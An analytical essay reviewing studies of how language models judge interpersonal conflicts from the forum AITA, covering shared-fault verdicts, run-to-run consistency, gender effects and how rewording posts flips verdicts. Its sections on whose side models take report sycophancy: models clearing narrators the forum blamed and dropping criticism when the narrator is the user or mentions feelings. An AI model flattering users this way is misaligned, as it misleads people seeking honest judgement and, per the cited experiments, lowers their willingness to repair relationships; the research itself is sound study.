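Two studies from autumn 2026 use the same forum but coarser labels. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses only two verdicts, YTA and NTA. It counts the forum's ESH as YTA and NAH as NTA, and leaves out INFO, so it has no shared-fault answers to count.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) keeps more detail from each answer. Models reply freely, and another model sorts the replies into YTA, NTA, "mixed" and "other". The mixed category includes ESH, NAH, conditional replies and advice without a verdict. A large mixed share could therefore come from a model that often blames both parties or from one that avoids blaming anyone.

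Shared-fault answers could outnumber those in the mixed category, because under the sorting instructions a reply counts as YTA if the narrator is "mostly" in the wrong. If a model replies that the narrator bears 70% of the blame for a quarrel and the roommate 30%, a reader would call this shared fault, but the sorting model could label it YTA, which counts as one-sided.

### Do the models agree with themselves and each other?

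Verdict shares can stay nearly the same from one run to the next while the verdicts on individual posts change. Gemma's ESH share was 24.5%, 23.7% and 24.5% in its three runs, but Gemma was one of the least consistent of the seven models on individual posts. Someone who pastes a quarrel into a chatbot could therefore get a different verdict by asking again, even if the model's overall shares are stable.

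Sachdeva and van Nuenen measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement between judges:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement statistic compares repeated runs of each model with one another, and each model with the forum. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Model | α with itself | α with the forum |
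|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | −0.52 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.37 | −0.29 |

Agreement between different models ranged from −0.64, for Claude Haiku and Mistral, to 0.33, for Claude Haiku and PaLM 2. Most models agreed with themselves far more than with each other, so random variation between runs can't explain all the differences between models. Mistral was fairly consistent in giving verdicts that the forum rarely gave.

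However, the reported alpha of −0.52 between Mistral and the forum is below the minimum for the version of alpha that naturally suits verdicts. Verdicts are categories, so that version treats any two different labels as equally far apart. Given the verdict shares of Mistral and the forum, it cannot fall below about −0.38, even if they disagree on every post.

The calculation probably treated the labels as numbers. If we number them from 1 to 5 in the order NTA, YTA, NAH, ESH, INFO, measure disagreement by squared distance, and assume that the model's verdicts are unrelated to the forum's, alpha is −0.54 for Mistral and −0.28 for Llama 2, very close to the reported −0.52 and −0.29. On this scale, a disagreement between NTA and ESH counts nine times as much as one between NTA and YTA, which makes no moral sense.

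The calculation just given yields negative alphas even for unrelated verdicts, because the shares are so different, although the paper describes negative values as systematic disagreement. The alphas are probably good enough to tell Claude Haiku's consistency from Llama 2's, but I wouldn't rely on small differences in alpha.

For each post, Sachdeva and van Nuenen also compared how many of the seven models gave a certain verdict with the share of commenters who gave the same one. On most posts, three to five models agreed. As the number of models answering ESH rose to five, the average share of commenters answering ESH rose too. The pattern didn't hold for six or seven models, probably because that many hardly ever agreed on ESH. So the models' shared-fault verdicts aren't just noise, even though several models gave far too many of them.

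Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each of the four newer models three times on the original posts at a temperature of 0.4, which allows only moderate randomness. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3, the least consistent of the four, did so on 86.6%.

They also collected 15 answers from each model on 200 of the posts and calculated the entropy of each model's verdicts, divided by log 5 so that it runs from 0 to 1. The averages were 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3. For comparison, a post on which 14 answers match and one differs scores 0.152.

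Any two of these models gave the same verdict on 63.4% to 77.3% of posts, with an average of 70.8%. Qwen agreed least with the others. Someone who takes the same quarrel to two of the models will therefore get different verdicts about three times in ten, much more often than if they asked one model twice.

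## What do models say when the community has voted that both sides are at fault?

No published study of recent models seems to report how often they blame only one side in posts whose official verdict is ESH. That rate could be calculated from one row of a confusion table, which compares the community's verdicts with the model's. The ESH row lists how many of these posts the model labeled NTA, YTA, ESH, NAH and INFO.

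The published results support only a rough guess. PaLM 2 and Claude Haiku, which took a side on about 95% of all posts, very probably took a side on most ESH posts too. The models tested on posts from 2025 took sides less often, and may well have done so on fewer than half of ESH posts.

### Numbers that answer a different question

Some large tests leave out ESH posts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses 2,000 posts from the forum whose top comment was YTA. This test can measure how often a model wrongly clears the narrator, but not how it handles quarrels in which both people behaved badly.

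Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed how posts were written and found that 50.6% of ESH verdicts flipped. That figure covers posts the model had first judged ESH, whatever the community thought, so it doesn't measure how models judge posts the community voted ESH. Another of their tests includes 300 texts labelled ESH, but the labels are GPT-4.1's verdicts, so a shared-fault quarrel that GPT-4.1 mistook for NTA counted as NTA. The 50.6% does suggest that a model's one-sided rate would depend on how the narrators wrote their posts.

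The post about emergency contraception isn't evidence here either. Gemma answered ESH, but the forum's verdict was YTA, so the answer belongs in the YTA row.

### Classifiers trained on the forum

The closest available result to a separate one for ESH posts comes from models that are now very old. In *'Am I the Bad One'?*, Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022) collected 110,718 posts from 2020 and 2021, of which 4,966 (4.5%) had an official verdict of ESH, more than twice the share in the 2022–23 posts. They merged ESH with YTA as "at fault" and NTA with NAH as "not at fault", trained several small language models on three quarters of the posts, and tested them on the rest. The models' only input was the post, and their output was one of the two classes.

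Two of the models, ALBERT and Longformer, answered "not at fault" on every test post, including those the community had voted ESH (both sides at fault). They were still 78% accurate, because 78% of the posts were in the "not at fault" class. Each model's test set had about 6,000 at-fault posts. ESH made up 20.6% of the at-fault class, so roughly 1,250 of these would have been ESH.

BERT did slightly better, identifying 203 of its 6,026 at-fault posts. If all 203 were ESH, it still cleared the narrator on 84% of the ESH posts, and any other split would make that figure higher. If it identified ESH and YTA posts at the same rate, the figure was about 97%. These percentages count only one of the two one-sided errors, clearing the narrator, and they include any posts that a five-verdict model would have called NAH.

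Alhassan and colleagues also trained models on sets with equal numbers of at-fault and not-at-fault posts, and accuracy rose to as much as 88%. The paper describes one of these sets as posts of 316 to 512 words and another as posts of more than 512 words, each with 24,000 at-fault posts. The two descriptions can't both be right, because the whole collection has only 24,105 at-fault posts. The most likely explanation is that the length limits applied only to the not-at-fault posts, so the models may simply have learned to recognize long posts.

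If so, every not-at-fault post in the longer set had more than 512 words, while about three quarters of the at-fault posts were shorter. A program that called only the short posts "at fault" would get all of the not-at-fault posts and 75% of the at-fault posts right, for an accuracy of 87.5%. RoBERTa got 99% and 75% right, for an accuracy of 87%. This match is so close that the balanced results are poor evidence that these models could recognize fault of any kind.

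Lourie and colleagues kept all five verdicts, so their classifiers could answer ESH. Macro F1 is the average of a classifier's F1 scores on the five verdicts, so multiplying it by five gives their sum. A program that always answers NTA has a macro F1 of 0.161 on the test posts, which gives a sum of 0.8, all from NTA. RoBERTa's sum was about 1.5. If it also scored 0.8 on NTA, and 0.5 on YTA, the next most common verdict, then its scores on ESH, NAH and INFO added up to about 0.2, an average of 0.07. The actual scores could be distributed differently, but RoBERTa could have scored well on ESH only if it did badly on a much more common verdict.

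These classifiers learned from the forum's verdicts, whereas a chatbot usually gets only a prompt that defines the verdicts. The classifiers' failures show how easily a system trained to be accurate can ignore a rare verdict, but they are weak evidence about chatbots.

### What overall shares can prove

Let *e* be the share of posts that the community judged ESH and *m* the share to which the model answered ESH. If *m* is smaller than *e*, the model doesn't have enough ESH answers to go round, so the fraction of ESH posts it misses is at least

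1 − *m*/*e*

In the 2022–23 data, this applies only to PaLM 2. The forum judged 2.1% of posts ESH, or about 227, and PaLM 2 judged 1.8% ESH, or about 195. Even if the forum agreed with every one of PaLM 2's ESH verdicts, PaLM 2 missed about 32 of the 227, or about 14%. Because the shares are rounded to a tenth of a point, the true minimum could be anywhere from 10% to 19%.

If *m* is at least *e*, the shares alone don't show that the model missed any ESH posts. GPT-4 answered ESH on 5.7% of posts, or about 617, which could include all 227 of the forum's ESH posts or none of them. The same is true of Mistral, although it answered ESH on more than a third of all posts.

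A miss isn't necessarily one-sided, because the model may have answered NAH or INFO instead. To prove one-sided errors from shares alone, one has to add up all the answers that don't pick a side. If *u* is the model's combined share of ESH, NAH and INFO, its one-sided rate on ESH posts is at least

1 − *u*/*e*

when *u* is smaller than *e*, and otherwise the shares guarantee nothing. PaLM 2's *u* was 4.5%, more than double the forum's 2.1%. It could therefore have answered ESH or NAH on all 227 posts and have a one-sided rate of zero. None of the other six models had a smaller *u*. Each of the seven also gave more than enough one-sided verdicts to cover all 227 posts, so a rate of 100% is possible too. For the quantity that matters most here, the overall shares rule out nothing.

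Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that DeepSeek-V3.2 answered ESH on at most 17 of the 1,000 disputed posts from early 2025 that it debated. If the forum had voted ESH on 50 of those posts, DeepSeek would have missed at least 33, or 66%. But it also answered NAH on about 42 posts and INFO on 3, which could account for all of those misses, so its one-sided rate could still be zero. The totals would prove that it made a one-sided error only if the forum had voted ESH on more than about 62 posts.

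### The rate to expect by chance

Suppose someone counted GPT-4's verdicts on the ESH posts and found that 85% were one-sided. That rate would be terrible for people asking for advice, but it would be no evidence that GPT-4 could tell a shared-fault quarrel from any other. GPT-4 gave one-sided verdicts on 87.7% of all posts, and if its verdicts were unrelated to the posts' content, its rate on ESH posts would be about the same. With only 227 ESH posts, chance alone could move that rate by four points either way.

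Mistral took a side on only 13.8% of posts, so the same 85% would mean it was taking a side about six times as often as usual when the community blamed both people.

The chance rate can also help us guess the missing row. PaLM 2 declined to take a side on 4.6% of posts. For its one-sided rate on ESH posts to fall below 50%, it would have to decline on more than half of them, about 11 times its overall rate. The table gives the same calculation for other models. The first three rows use the 2022–23 posts, and the last three use the disputed posts of 2025.

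| Model | One-sided rate expected by chance | How many times more often the model must decline to take a side on ESH posts to get below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 95.4% | 11 |
| Claude Haiku | 95.2% | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 87.7% | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.0% | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.7% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.7% | 1.5 |

To pass 50%, PaLM 2 would need at least 114 of its slightly under 500 answers that didn't take a side to fall on the forum's 227 ESH posts. That 11-fold increase is possible, but it is a lot to expect from a model that agreed only weakly with the forum overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash would need only a modest ability to recognize shared fault. GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 are in between, and it is hard to predict which side of 50% they would fall on.

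The direction of the errors should also be compared with a chance rate. GPT-4 cleared the narrator in 86% of its one-sided verdicts across all posts. If it also cleared the narrator in 86% of its one-sided errors on ESH posts, those errors would favour narrators, but they wouldn't show that it is more lenient towards them in shared-fault quarrels than elsewhere.

A researcher who tests a model only on ESH posts can't calculate the chance rate, because there are no other posts to compare them with. The test needs a second group of posts with other verdicts, preferably from the same months and of about the same length, and both groups need the same prompt. ESH is so rare in a random sample that comparing with all posts gives nearly the same result as comparing with only the non-ESH posts, but if half of the sample is ESH, the results differ a lot and the comparison should be with the other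 half.

### Do ESH answers land on the right posts?

Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that the average share of ESH comments rose as the number of models answering ESH increased, up to five, which is some evidence that models tend to answer ESH when the community does. About 69% of ESH answers came from Mistral and Gemma, which gave that verdict very freely. When only one or two models answered ESH, they often included one of these two, whose ESH answers were weak evidence. A count of four or five needs at least two models that used the label more sparingly. If the seven models had answered ESH independently, only about one post in the set would have had five ESH answers. A steady rise up to five would be unlikely with so few posts, so the models were probably reacting to some of the same things in the posts.

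The comparison doesn't give the one-sided rate, for a couple of reasons. It uses the share of ESH comments instead of the official verdict, and an average can climb from, say, 3% to 15% while nearly all the official verdicts remain NTA or YTA. It also starts from the models' answers and looks up what the community thought, whereas the one-sided rate starts from the community's verdict. The two directions are related by

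P(model ESH | community ESH) = P(community ESH | model ESH) × *m*/*e*

and the results can look very different. Suppose GPT-4 caught 30% of the forum's ESH posts, or 68 of 227. That would be more than five times what chance would produce. But since GPT-4 answered ESH about 617 times, only 11% of its ESH answers would be on posts that the forum judged the same way. Someone who looked only at the 11% might conclude that GPT-4 had no idea what shared fault was. Someone who looked only at the 30% wouldn't notice the roughly 550 other posts on which it blamed both people and the forum didn't.

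In a preliminary reading of the answers, Sachdeva and van Nuenen also noticed that some models often chose YTA when the narrator had retaliated against someone who had wronged them. An example would be the narrator who throws out everything on the shelf because a roommate steals food. Retaliation can easily put both people at fault, so some of these YTA answers may have been on ESH posts. If so, the models blamed the narrator for retaliating but didn't blame the other person for the original offence. Sachdeva and van Nuenen don't give counts or name the models, and the forum may also have judged many of the posts YTA. Still, the observation is a reason not to assume that every one-sided error clears the narrator.

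### Data from which the row could be counted

Sachdeva and van Nuenen state that the code, debates and analysis outputs from their debate study are on GitHub and HuggingFace. If the files include the forum's verdicts and those that the three main models gave when judging alone, it would take an afternoon to count how often each model gave each of the five possible answers on posts that the forum voted ESH. The same count on the remaining posts would give the chance rate. Each model's three runs shouldn't count as three separate samples, because they repeat the same posts.

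This set probably contains at most 69 ESH posts, and with that many the margin of error would be about 12 points. Selecting posts for disagreement may also have left out some of the clearest cases.

The collection that Alhassan and colleagues published keeps the original verdict for each post alongside the merged class, so a researcher could give all 4,966 ESH posts to a current model with a five-verdict prompt. The margin of error on the model's one-sided rate would be about 1.4 percentage points. But a current model may have trained on these old threads, which would make the rate lower than on new quarrels, so a high rate would be more convincing than a low one.

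## When models choose one side, whose side do they choose?

Most models tested since 2025 tend to side with the narrator, at least on posts where the community clearly blamed the narrator. Nearly all of the evidence comes from two-verdict studies, which allow only "narrator at fault" and "narrator not at fault". These studies are well suited to measuring which side a model favours on ordinary posts, but they are much less informative about shared fault, because each one drops ESH or merges it with another verdict.

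### Clearing the guilty and blaming the innocent

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, gave five models 847 of the forum's top-rated posts. The official verdict was YTA on 454 and NTA or NAH on the other 393. The sample had no ESH posts, and the researchers also filtered out contested cases. They told each model to act as an impartial evaluator and answer Y or N on whether the person "acted like an asshole".

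The majority vote of the five models cleared the narrator on 155 of 431 YTA posts, or 36.0%. It blamed the narrator on only 38 of 382 NTA posts, or 9.9%. (These totals leave out 34 ties, which five models can produce only if at least one of them gives no usable answer.) The individual models varied a lot:

| Model | Blamed the narrator on YTA posts | Cleared the narrator on NTA posts |
|---|---|---|
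| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash disagreed with the forum on about a quarter of the posts in each group, so it showed almost no leniency. OpenAI's o4-mini blamed barely half of the narrators the forum blamed.

The 36.0% and 9.9% error rates come from a sample in which more than half of the narrators were at fault. On the forum, only about 18% of YTA and NTA posts from 2022–23 were YTA. If the same error rates held for 1,000 posts in that mix, the majority vote would wrongly clear about 66 narrators and wrongly blame about 81. It would answer YTA on about 197 posts, compared with the forum's 182, so it would look slightly harsh overall.

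So the models may be no more lenient than the forum on average. An imperfect judge who expects most narrators to be in the right will make this pattern of errors by deciding doubtful cases in the narrator's favor. Even so, more than a third of narrators who are in the wrong would be told that they did nothing wrong.

Li, Kang and De Bie also had DeepSeek R1 translate the posts into Chinese. On the YTA posts, the rate at which DeepSeek and Qwen blamed the narrator fell by more than 20%. The translation may have softened the stories, so the drop isn't necessarily an effect of the language itself, but Claude's rate hardly changed on the same translations.

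### Half of the narrators in the wrong

A larger test gave worse results. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports that 11 models, replying freely to 2,000 YTA posts, affirmed on average that the narrator was not at fault in 51% of them. One narrator had left rubbish hanging on a branch in a park that had no bins. *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that ChatGPT blamed the park and called the narrator "commendable" for looking for a bin. An upvoted human answer explained that parks omit bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home.

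Every narrator in this benchmark is in the wrong by the forum's standard, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score. A reply that blamed both people presumably wouldn't count as clearing the narrator, but the 51% figure doesn't show how many of the other replies blamed both.

The human baseline in this comparison is 0% because the researchers selected posts that the top comment had judged YTA. In an experiment for *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 200 people judged posts on which both the top comment and a model had blamed the narrator, and 27% of the time they thought the narrator was not in the wrong. That figure would probably be higher on the full set of YTA posts, which includes cases where the models disagreed with Reddit. The models' 51% is therefore well above the rate expected from a typical reader, but by much less than 51 points.

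Replies that clear the narrator also affect the people who read them. In one experiment, 804 people imagined being a narrator whom the forum had blamed in a conflict, and read either an affirming or a critical reply. Those who read the affirming reply rated themselves about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about one and a half points less willing to repair the relationship. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds, and the differences shrank to about one point and half a point. Participants still rated the affirming replies as better. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 includes three experiments with 2,405 participants in all, and co-author Cinoo Lee told O'Brien that delivering the same content in a more neutral tone made no difference. The experiments measured intentions, not actual apologies. They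 also compared affirmation with criticism, so it remains unknown how people would react to hearing that both sides were wrong.

### A gentler standard or deference to the user?

A model may clear a narrator because its moral standards are more lenient than Reddit's, in which case it should also clear a stranger who did the same thing. Or it may clear the narrator because it is talking to them. To distinguish these explanations, in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 200 posts in two ways. They first asked for comments on "the narrator's actions", using five wordings and taking the majority result. They then sent the same post as a user's own message, with no instructions.

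The models often dropped their criticism of the narrator when the narrator was the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 27.7% of the posts where it had found fault with the narrator, GPT-5 on 40.6% and Llama 3.3 70B on 46.3%. The reverse, where a model found fault with the narrator only when the narrator was the user, happened on two posts for GPT-5, one for Llama and none for Claude.

GPT-4.1 classified the replies under instructions to count partial, conditional and shared blame as blame, so a reply telling the user that both people had behaved badly would still count as blaming the user. A criticism counted as having disappeared only if the second answer didn't blame the user at all. But the classification doesn't record whether the first answer blamed one person or both, or whether the second blamed the other person. A reply that only offered sympathy would count as finding no fault.

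The models withdrew even more of their criticisms when told how the user had been feeling. A note that the user had been lonely raised the share withdrawn by 12.9 percentage points on average, and a note about distress raised it by 10.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the emotion. Even joy added 7.8 points on average, so vulnerability can't be the whole explanation. Any mention of the user's feelings seems to make the models less critical.

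A smaller change to the text can have a similar effect. In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton used arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in a personal attack. They replaced one editor's username with "Me" and asked whose behaviour was more problematic. When "Me" was the attacker, four models blamed the attacker 8.2 points less often on average, and 9.9 points less often if the researchers hid the attack. Since nothing else in the conversation changed, the label must have caused the shift. The models had to name exactly one editor, so they could not blame both.

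The newest models show less of this. For *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, the researchers rewrote YTA posts so that the narrator became "Person A", and compared each model's reply to the user with its reply about Person A. The score is

P(softer on the user) + ½ × P(same judgement)

so 0.5 means that a model favours neither. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means that replies softer on the user outnumbered replies softer on Person A by 12 percentage points.

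These results are compatible with the earlier ones. The models are newer, and Li, Menon and colleagues changed both who the narrator was and whether the prompt asked for an assessment at once. Some of the criticisms may have disappeared because the prompt didn't ask for them.

A score near 0.5 doesn't mean that a model agrees with the forum, either. GPT-5.6 Terra and the top comment both blamed the narrator on 949 of 1,892 posts, compared with only 350 for Llama 4 Scout and the top comment. The models' other replies didn't all clear the narrator. Some were ESH, NAH or undecided, which the sorting model classed as "mixed". A model can also be more lenient than Reddit without giving its user special treatment.

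The comparison with Person A also misses much of what matters for shared fault, because it counts two replies as the same judgement if both find the narrator wrong about the act, even if only one also blames somebody else. In one case, a student ran off with a volleyball as a joke, and a friend tackled the student and crushed the phone in the student's pocket. The student wanted the friend to pay. The reply to the student was YTA. The reply about Person A put most of the responsibility on Person A but added that the friend wasn't entirely without responsibility. These counted as the same judgement.

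The paper's main argument is that researchers often mistake receptiveness for deference. A receptive reply acknowledges the other person's point of view but may still disagree with it. When GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote human comments to be more receptive, 97.9% of the rewrites kept the original verdict, but the rewrites scored much higher on common measures of sycophancy, such as validation and positivity. The 200 participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. A study of whose side models take therefore has to score "I can see why you were angry, but you were wrong" as a YTA verdict.

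### The gender of the two parties

Models also judge the same conflict differently depending on whether the people in it are men or women. In *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, GPT-4o rewrote each of 11,270 posts in four versions, one for each combination of male or female narrator and male or female other party. Four models judged every version. The table gives the percentage of posts on which each model answered YTA.

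| Model | Man in conflict with man | Man in conflict with woman | Woman in conflict with man | Woman in conflict with woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 23 | 13 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen-32B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The narrator is the first person named in each column. Changing the narrator from a man to a woman made little difference, but changing the other party from a man to a woman raised the rate of blame in every model.

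The paper's summary sounds more dramatic because it uses odds. It reports that a female other party multiplies the odds of the narrator being blamed by 2.7 to 9.2, and that a female narrator lowers them by 9% to 52%. The 9.2 is for GPT-5 mini, whose YTA rate for male narrators rose from 14% to 23% when the other party was female. Both figures are right, because the odds ratio describes the effect within a given post. Most posts get the same verdict in all four versions, and the effect shows up mainly in borderline cases. Gender changed 5.2% to 19.1% of verdicts, depending on the model, and 64% to 73% of those changes favoured the woman.

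Some flips would occur even if the model judged the same text twice, but random flips should go equally in both directions. Swapping one person's gender can also turn a same-sex couple into a different-sex one. In the 6,855 posts that weren't about romantic partners, the odds of blame were still about 2 to 4 times as high in all four models when the other party was female, though the effect was smaller than in posts about romantic partners.

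The study mostly leaves out shared fault. The researchers kept only posts with at least 70% agreement on YTA or NTA, which removed nearly every quarrel where the crowd blamed both people. They also instructed the models to answer YTA if everyone was at fault. In one post, a man refused to move near his partner's university because he doubted that the degree was worth the cost. All four models answered NTA when the partner was a man, and three answered YTA when the partner was a woman. GPT-5 mini's explanation began "You're both at fault" and later called the girlfriend childish.

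The study counts that flip as favouring women, and it did make the model harsher on the man, but it also replaced a one-sided verdict with a shared-fault one. If many of the flips were like this, models would sometimes be less one-sided when the other party was a woman. If most went straight from clearing the narrator to blaming only the narrator, the models would be just as one-sided but would have switched sides. The YTA rates are the same in both cases.

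Weak evidence supports the second possibility. On about 15% of the posts, the models also rated the other party on several ten-point scales. They rated women 0.34 to 0.55 points less responsible for the conflict than men who had behaved in the same way. A model that rates the other party as less at fault should be less likely to answer ESH, but the differences are small, and most of these posts were not about shared fault.

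### When the crowd is split

Leniency also appears on posts that divide the forum. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with 51,776 human judgements on 1,618 dilemmas. The researchers asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, then measured the difference between the model's share of "acceptable" answers and the human share. On the most contested dilemmas, the average difference was about 0.34 for the GPT models. If commenters were split evenly, a difference of that size would mean a model answered "acceptable" either 84% or 16% of the time. The researchers found that even the best models often defaulted to a single verdict on such dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

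They kept only YTA and NTA comments, which can badly distort a shared-fault thread. The invented thread from earlier had 40 ESH comments, 5 YTA and 5 NTA. Without the ESH comments, it becomes an even split and falls into the most contested group, although 90% of the commenters blamed the narrator. A model that always called the narrator's behaviour unacceptable would be as far from this "human" split as one that always called it acceptable.

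Such threads are rare, so they probably don't explain the main result. But it is unclear how many comments the filter removed, because the paper gives YTA and NTA a combined share of 98.6% of all judgements and separate shares of 27% and 63%, which add up to 90%.

### Models that are hard on narrators

Some models don't side with the narrator. Llama 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash often blamed only the narrator when they could choose from all five verdicts. In the gender study, Qwen-32B answered YTA on 25% of posts, while the community blamed the narrator on about 20%. The other three models answered YTA less often than the community, though GPT-5 mini came close at 18%.

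When Li, Menon and colleagues asked about "the narrator's actions", Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault on 94% of the 200 posts, and the most lenient model, Qwen 2.5 7B, did so on 58%. After the models withdrew some criticisms, Claude still found fault with the user on about 68% of posts, compared with about 48% for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper doesn't give the forum's verdicts on these posts, so we can't tell whether 94% is too harsh. The prompt asked only about the narrator, and the slightest criticism counted as blame. Many of the 94% could therefore be shared-fault judgements, so the figure shouldn't be read as a YTA rate.

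The Wikipedia experiment measures unfair blame more directly, because one editor had demonstrably made the attack. When "Me" was someone other than the attacker, Mistral 7B still named "Me" as the more problematic person 21.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.8% for GPT-4.1 mini. When the attacker was "Me", Mistral became only 3.1 points less likely to blame them, compared with 19.6 points for Llama and 2.1 points for GPT-4.1 mini. Mistral was therefore less protective of the narrator than Llama, but also worse at identifying the attacker. Some of these "wrong" answers may be defensible, because an attacker isn't always the person who behaved worst overall.

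### From YTA posts to shared-fault posts

Merging ESH with YTA strengthens some conclusions about leniency. In the gender study, the DeepSeek model answered YTA on only 4% of posts. Even if every one of those answers fell on a post where the community blamed the narrator, the model cleared the narrator on about 80% of such posts. It was instructed to answer YTA if everyone was at fault, so its NTA answers don't include shared-fault verdicts unless it ignored the prompt. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 60% for Llama 3.1 70B.

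A yes-or-no question doesn't give that assurance. The test by Li, Kang and De Bie didn't specify how much fault counted as a yes, so a model could answer either way about a narrator who was 30% at fault. Some of the 36.0% of narrators whom the majority cleared might have received an ESH verdict if the models had been able to give one.

None of this shows how often the models clear the narrator on ESH posts, where the other party also behaved badly. The rate might well exceed the 36% or 51% found on YTA posts, where only the narrator is at fault. The narrator of an ESH post has usually described the other person's misconduct in detail, which could make it easier for a model to blame only that person.

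It could also be lower. A narrator who retaliated may have done something so blatant that the model blames only the narrator, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen noticed some models doing. A model that often excuses narrators on YTA posts may still correctly blame both people when both have obviously behaved badly.

Suppose two invented models each clear 36% of narrators on YTA posts, and then judge 100 ESH posts with all five verdicts available:

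| Verdict on ESH posts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| NTA | 60 | 15 |
| YTA | 10 | 60 |
| ESH | 30 | 25 |

Models A and B give one-sided verdicts at similar rates, 70% and 75%. But Model A clears the narrator in 86% of its one-sided verdicts, and Model B in only 20%. Both models are lenient on YTA posts, so their leniency on those posts doesn't reveal this difference.

A two-verdict test on the ESH posts themselves would reveal the difference, but it would count Model B's 60 YTA answers as correct.

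## How does the way the question is put change the division of blame?

A model may divide the blame for a quarrel differently depending on who tells the story, which labels it is given and whether it is asked for a verdict at all. Most of the evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's 2026 study of 2,939 posts from early 2025. They had a language model rewrite each post in eleven ways meant to keep the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B then gave a total of 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts. On a smaller sample, they also changed the prompt in three ways. In both parts, ESH and NAH verdicts changed much more often than NTA verdicts.

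### Eleven rewrites of the same quarrel

A flip is any change from the verdict the same model gave on the original post. The table gives an example of each rewrite and the share of verdicts that flipped, with all four models combined.

| Kind of change | Rewrite | Example | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Remove a minor sentence | The narrator's height, age and weight disappear | 7.9% |
| Surface | Change a trivial detail | A conversation now takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |
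| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm that day | 8.1% |
| Point of view | First person without forum language | "AITA for…" becomes "Am I at fault for…" | 21.3% |
| Point of view | Third person | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |
| Against the narrator | Admit a pattern | The narrator has reacted this way before | 12.1% |
| Against the narrator | Cite critics | Most people say the narrator overreacted | 11.6% |
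| Against the narrator | Express guilt | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| For the narrator | Claim to be justified | The narrator sees nothing wrong in the response | 11.0% |
| For the narrator | Describe the other party's pattern | A mother-in-law always expects others to pay | 10.6% |
| For the narrator | Cite supporters | Everyone says the narrator did the right thing | 9.1% |

Models sometimes change their verdict when they judge the same text twice, so some of these flips would have happened anyway. To measure this noise, van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the share of posts on which three runs on the original text didn't all agree. It ranges from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek. They conclude that the surface edits, which flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, had no effect beyond this noise.

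That yardstick overstates the noise, because three runs have more chances to disagree than the two verdicts compared in a flip. If one run out of three differs, only two of the three pairs disagree. The comparable noise is therefore about two thirds of the reported figure, or 2.6% for GPT-4.1 and 8.9% for DeepSeek. Surface edits, such as a remark about the weather, flipped 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 8.2% of DeepSeek's. These edits probably had a small effect on GPT-4.1, while DeepSeek's flips look like ordinary noise.

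The sentences that criticized the narrator moved 1,931 verdicts from clearing the narrator to faulting them, and 601 the other way. Unexpectedly, the sentences meant to help the narrator also moved more verdicts towards fault (1,404) than away from it (938). Having the narrator claim to be justified raised the share of YTA ("you're the asshole") verdicts by 1.9 percentage points.

In one post, a narrator was making tea and asked his girlfriend whether she really wanted a caffeinated one, because caffeine often made her anxious. She felt judged. Three of the four models answered NAH and the fourth answered NTA. The rewrite kept his actions the same but replaced his closing question about whether he was at fault with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The three models that had answered NAH switched to YTA, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

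Some flips of this kind are justified. A mother-in-law who always expects others to pay has behaved worse than one who asked once, and a narrator who admits to a habit has given the model new evidence. A flip caused by the narrator's confidence is harder to defend, although human readers may well react to that confidence too.

### Why ESH verdicts look so unstable

According to the preprint, rewriting the post changed 50.6% of the verdicts that blamed both people (ESH) and 54.0% of those that blamed neither (NAH), compared with 29.8% of those that blamed only the poster (YTA) and 8.9% of those that blamed only the other person (NTA).

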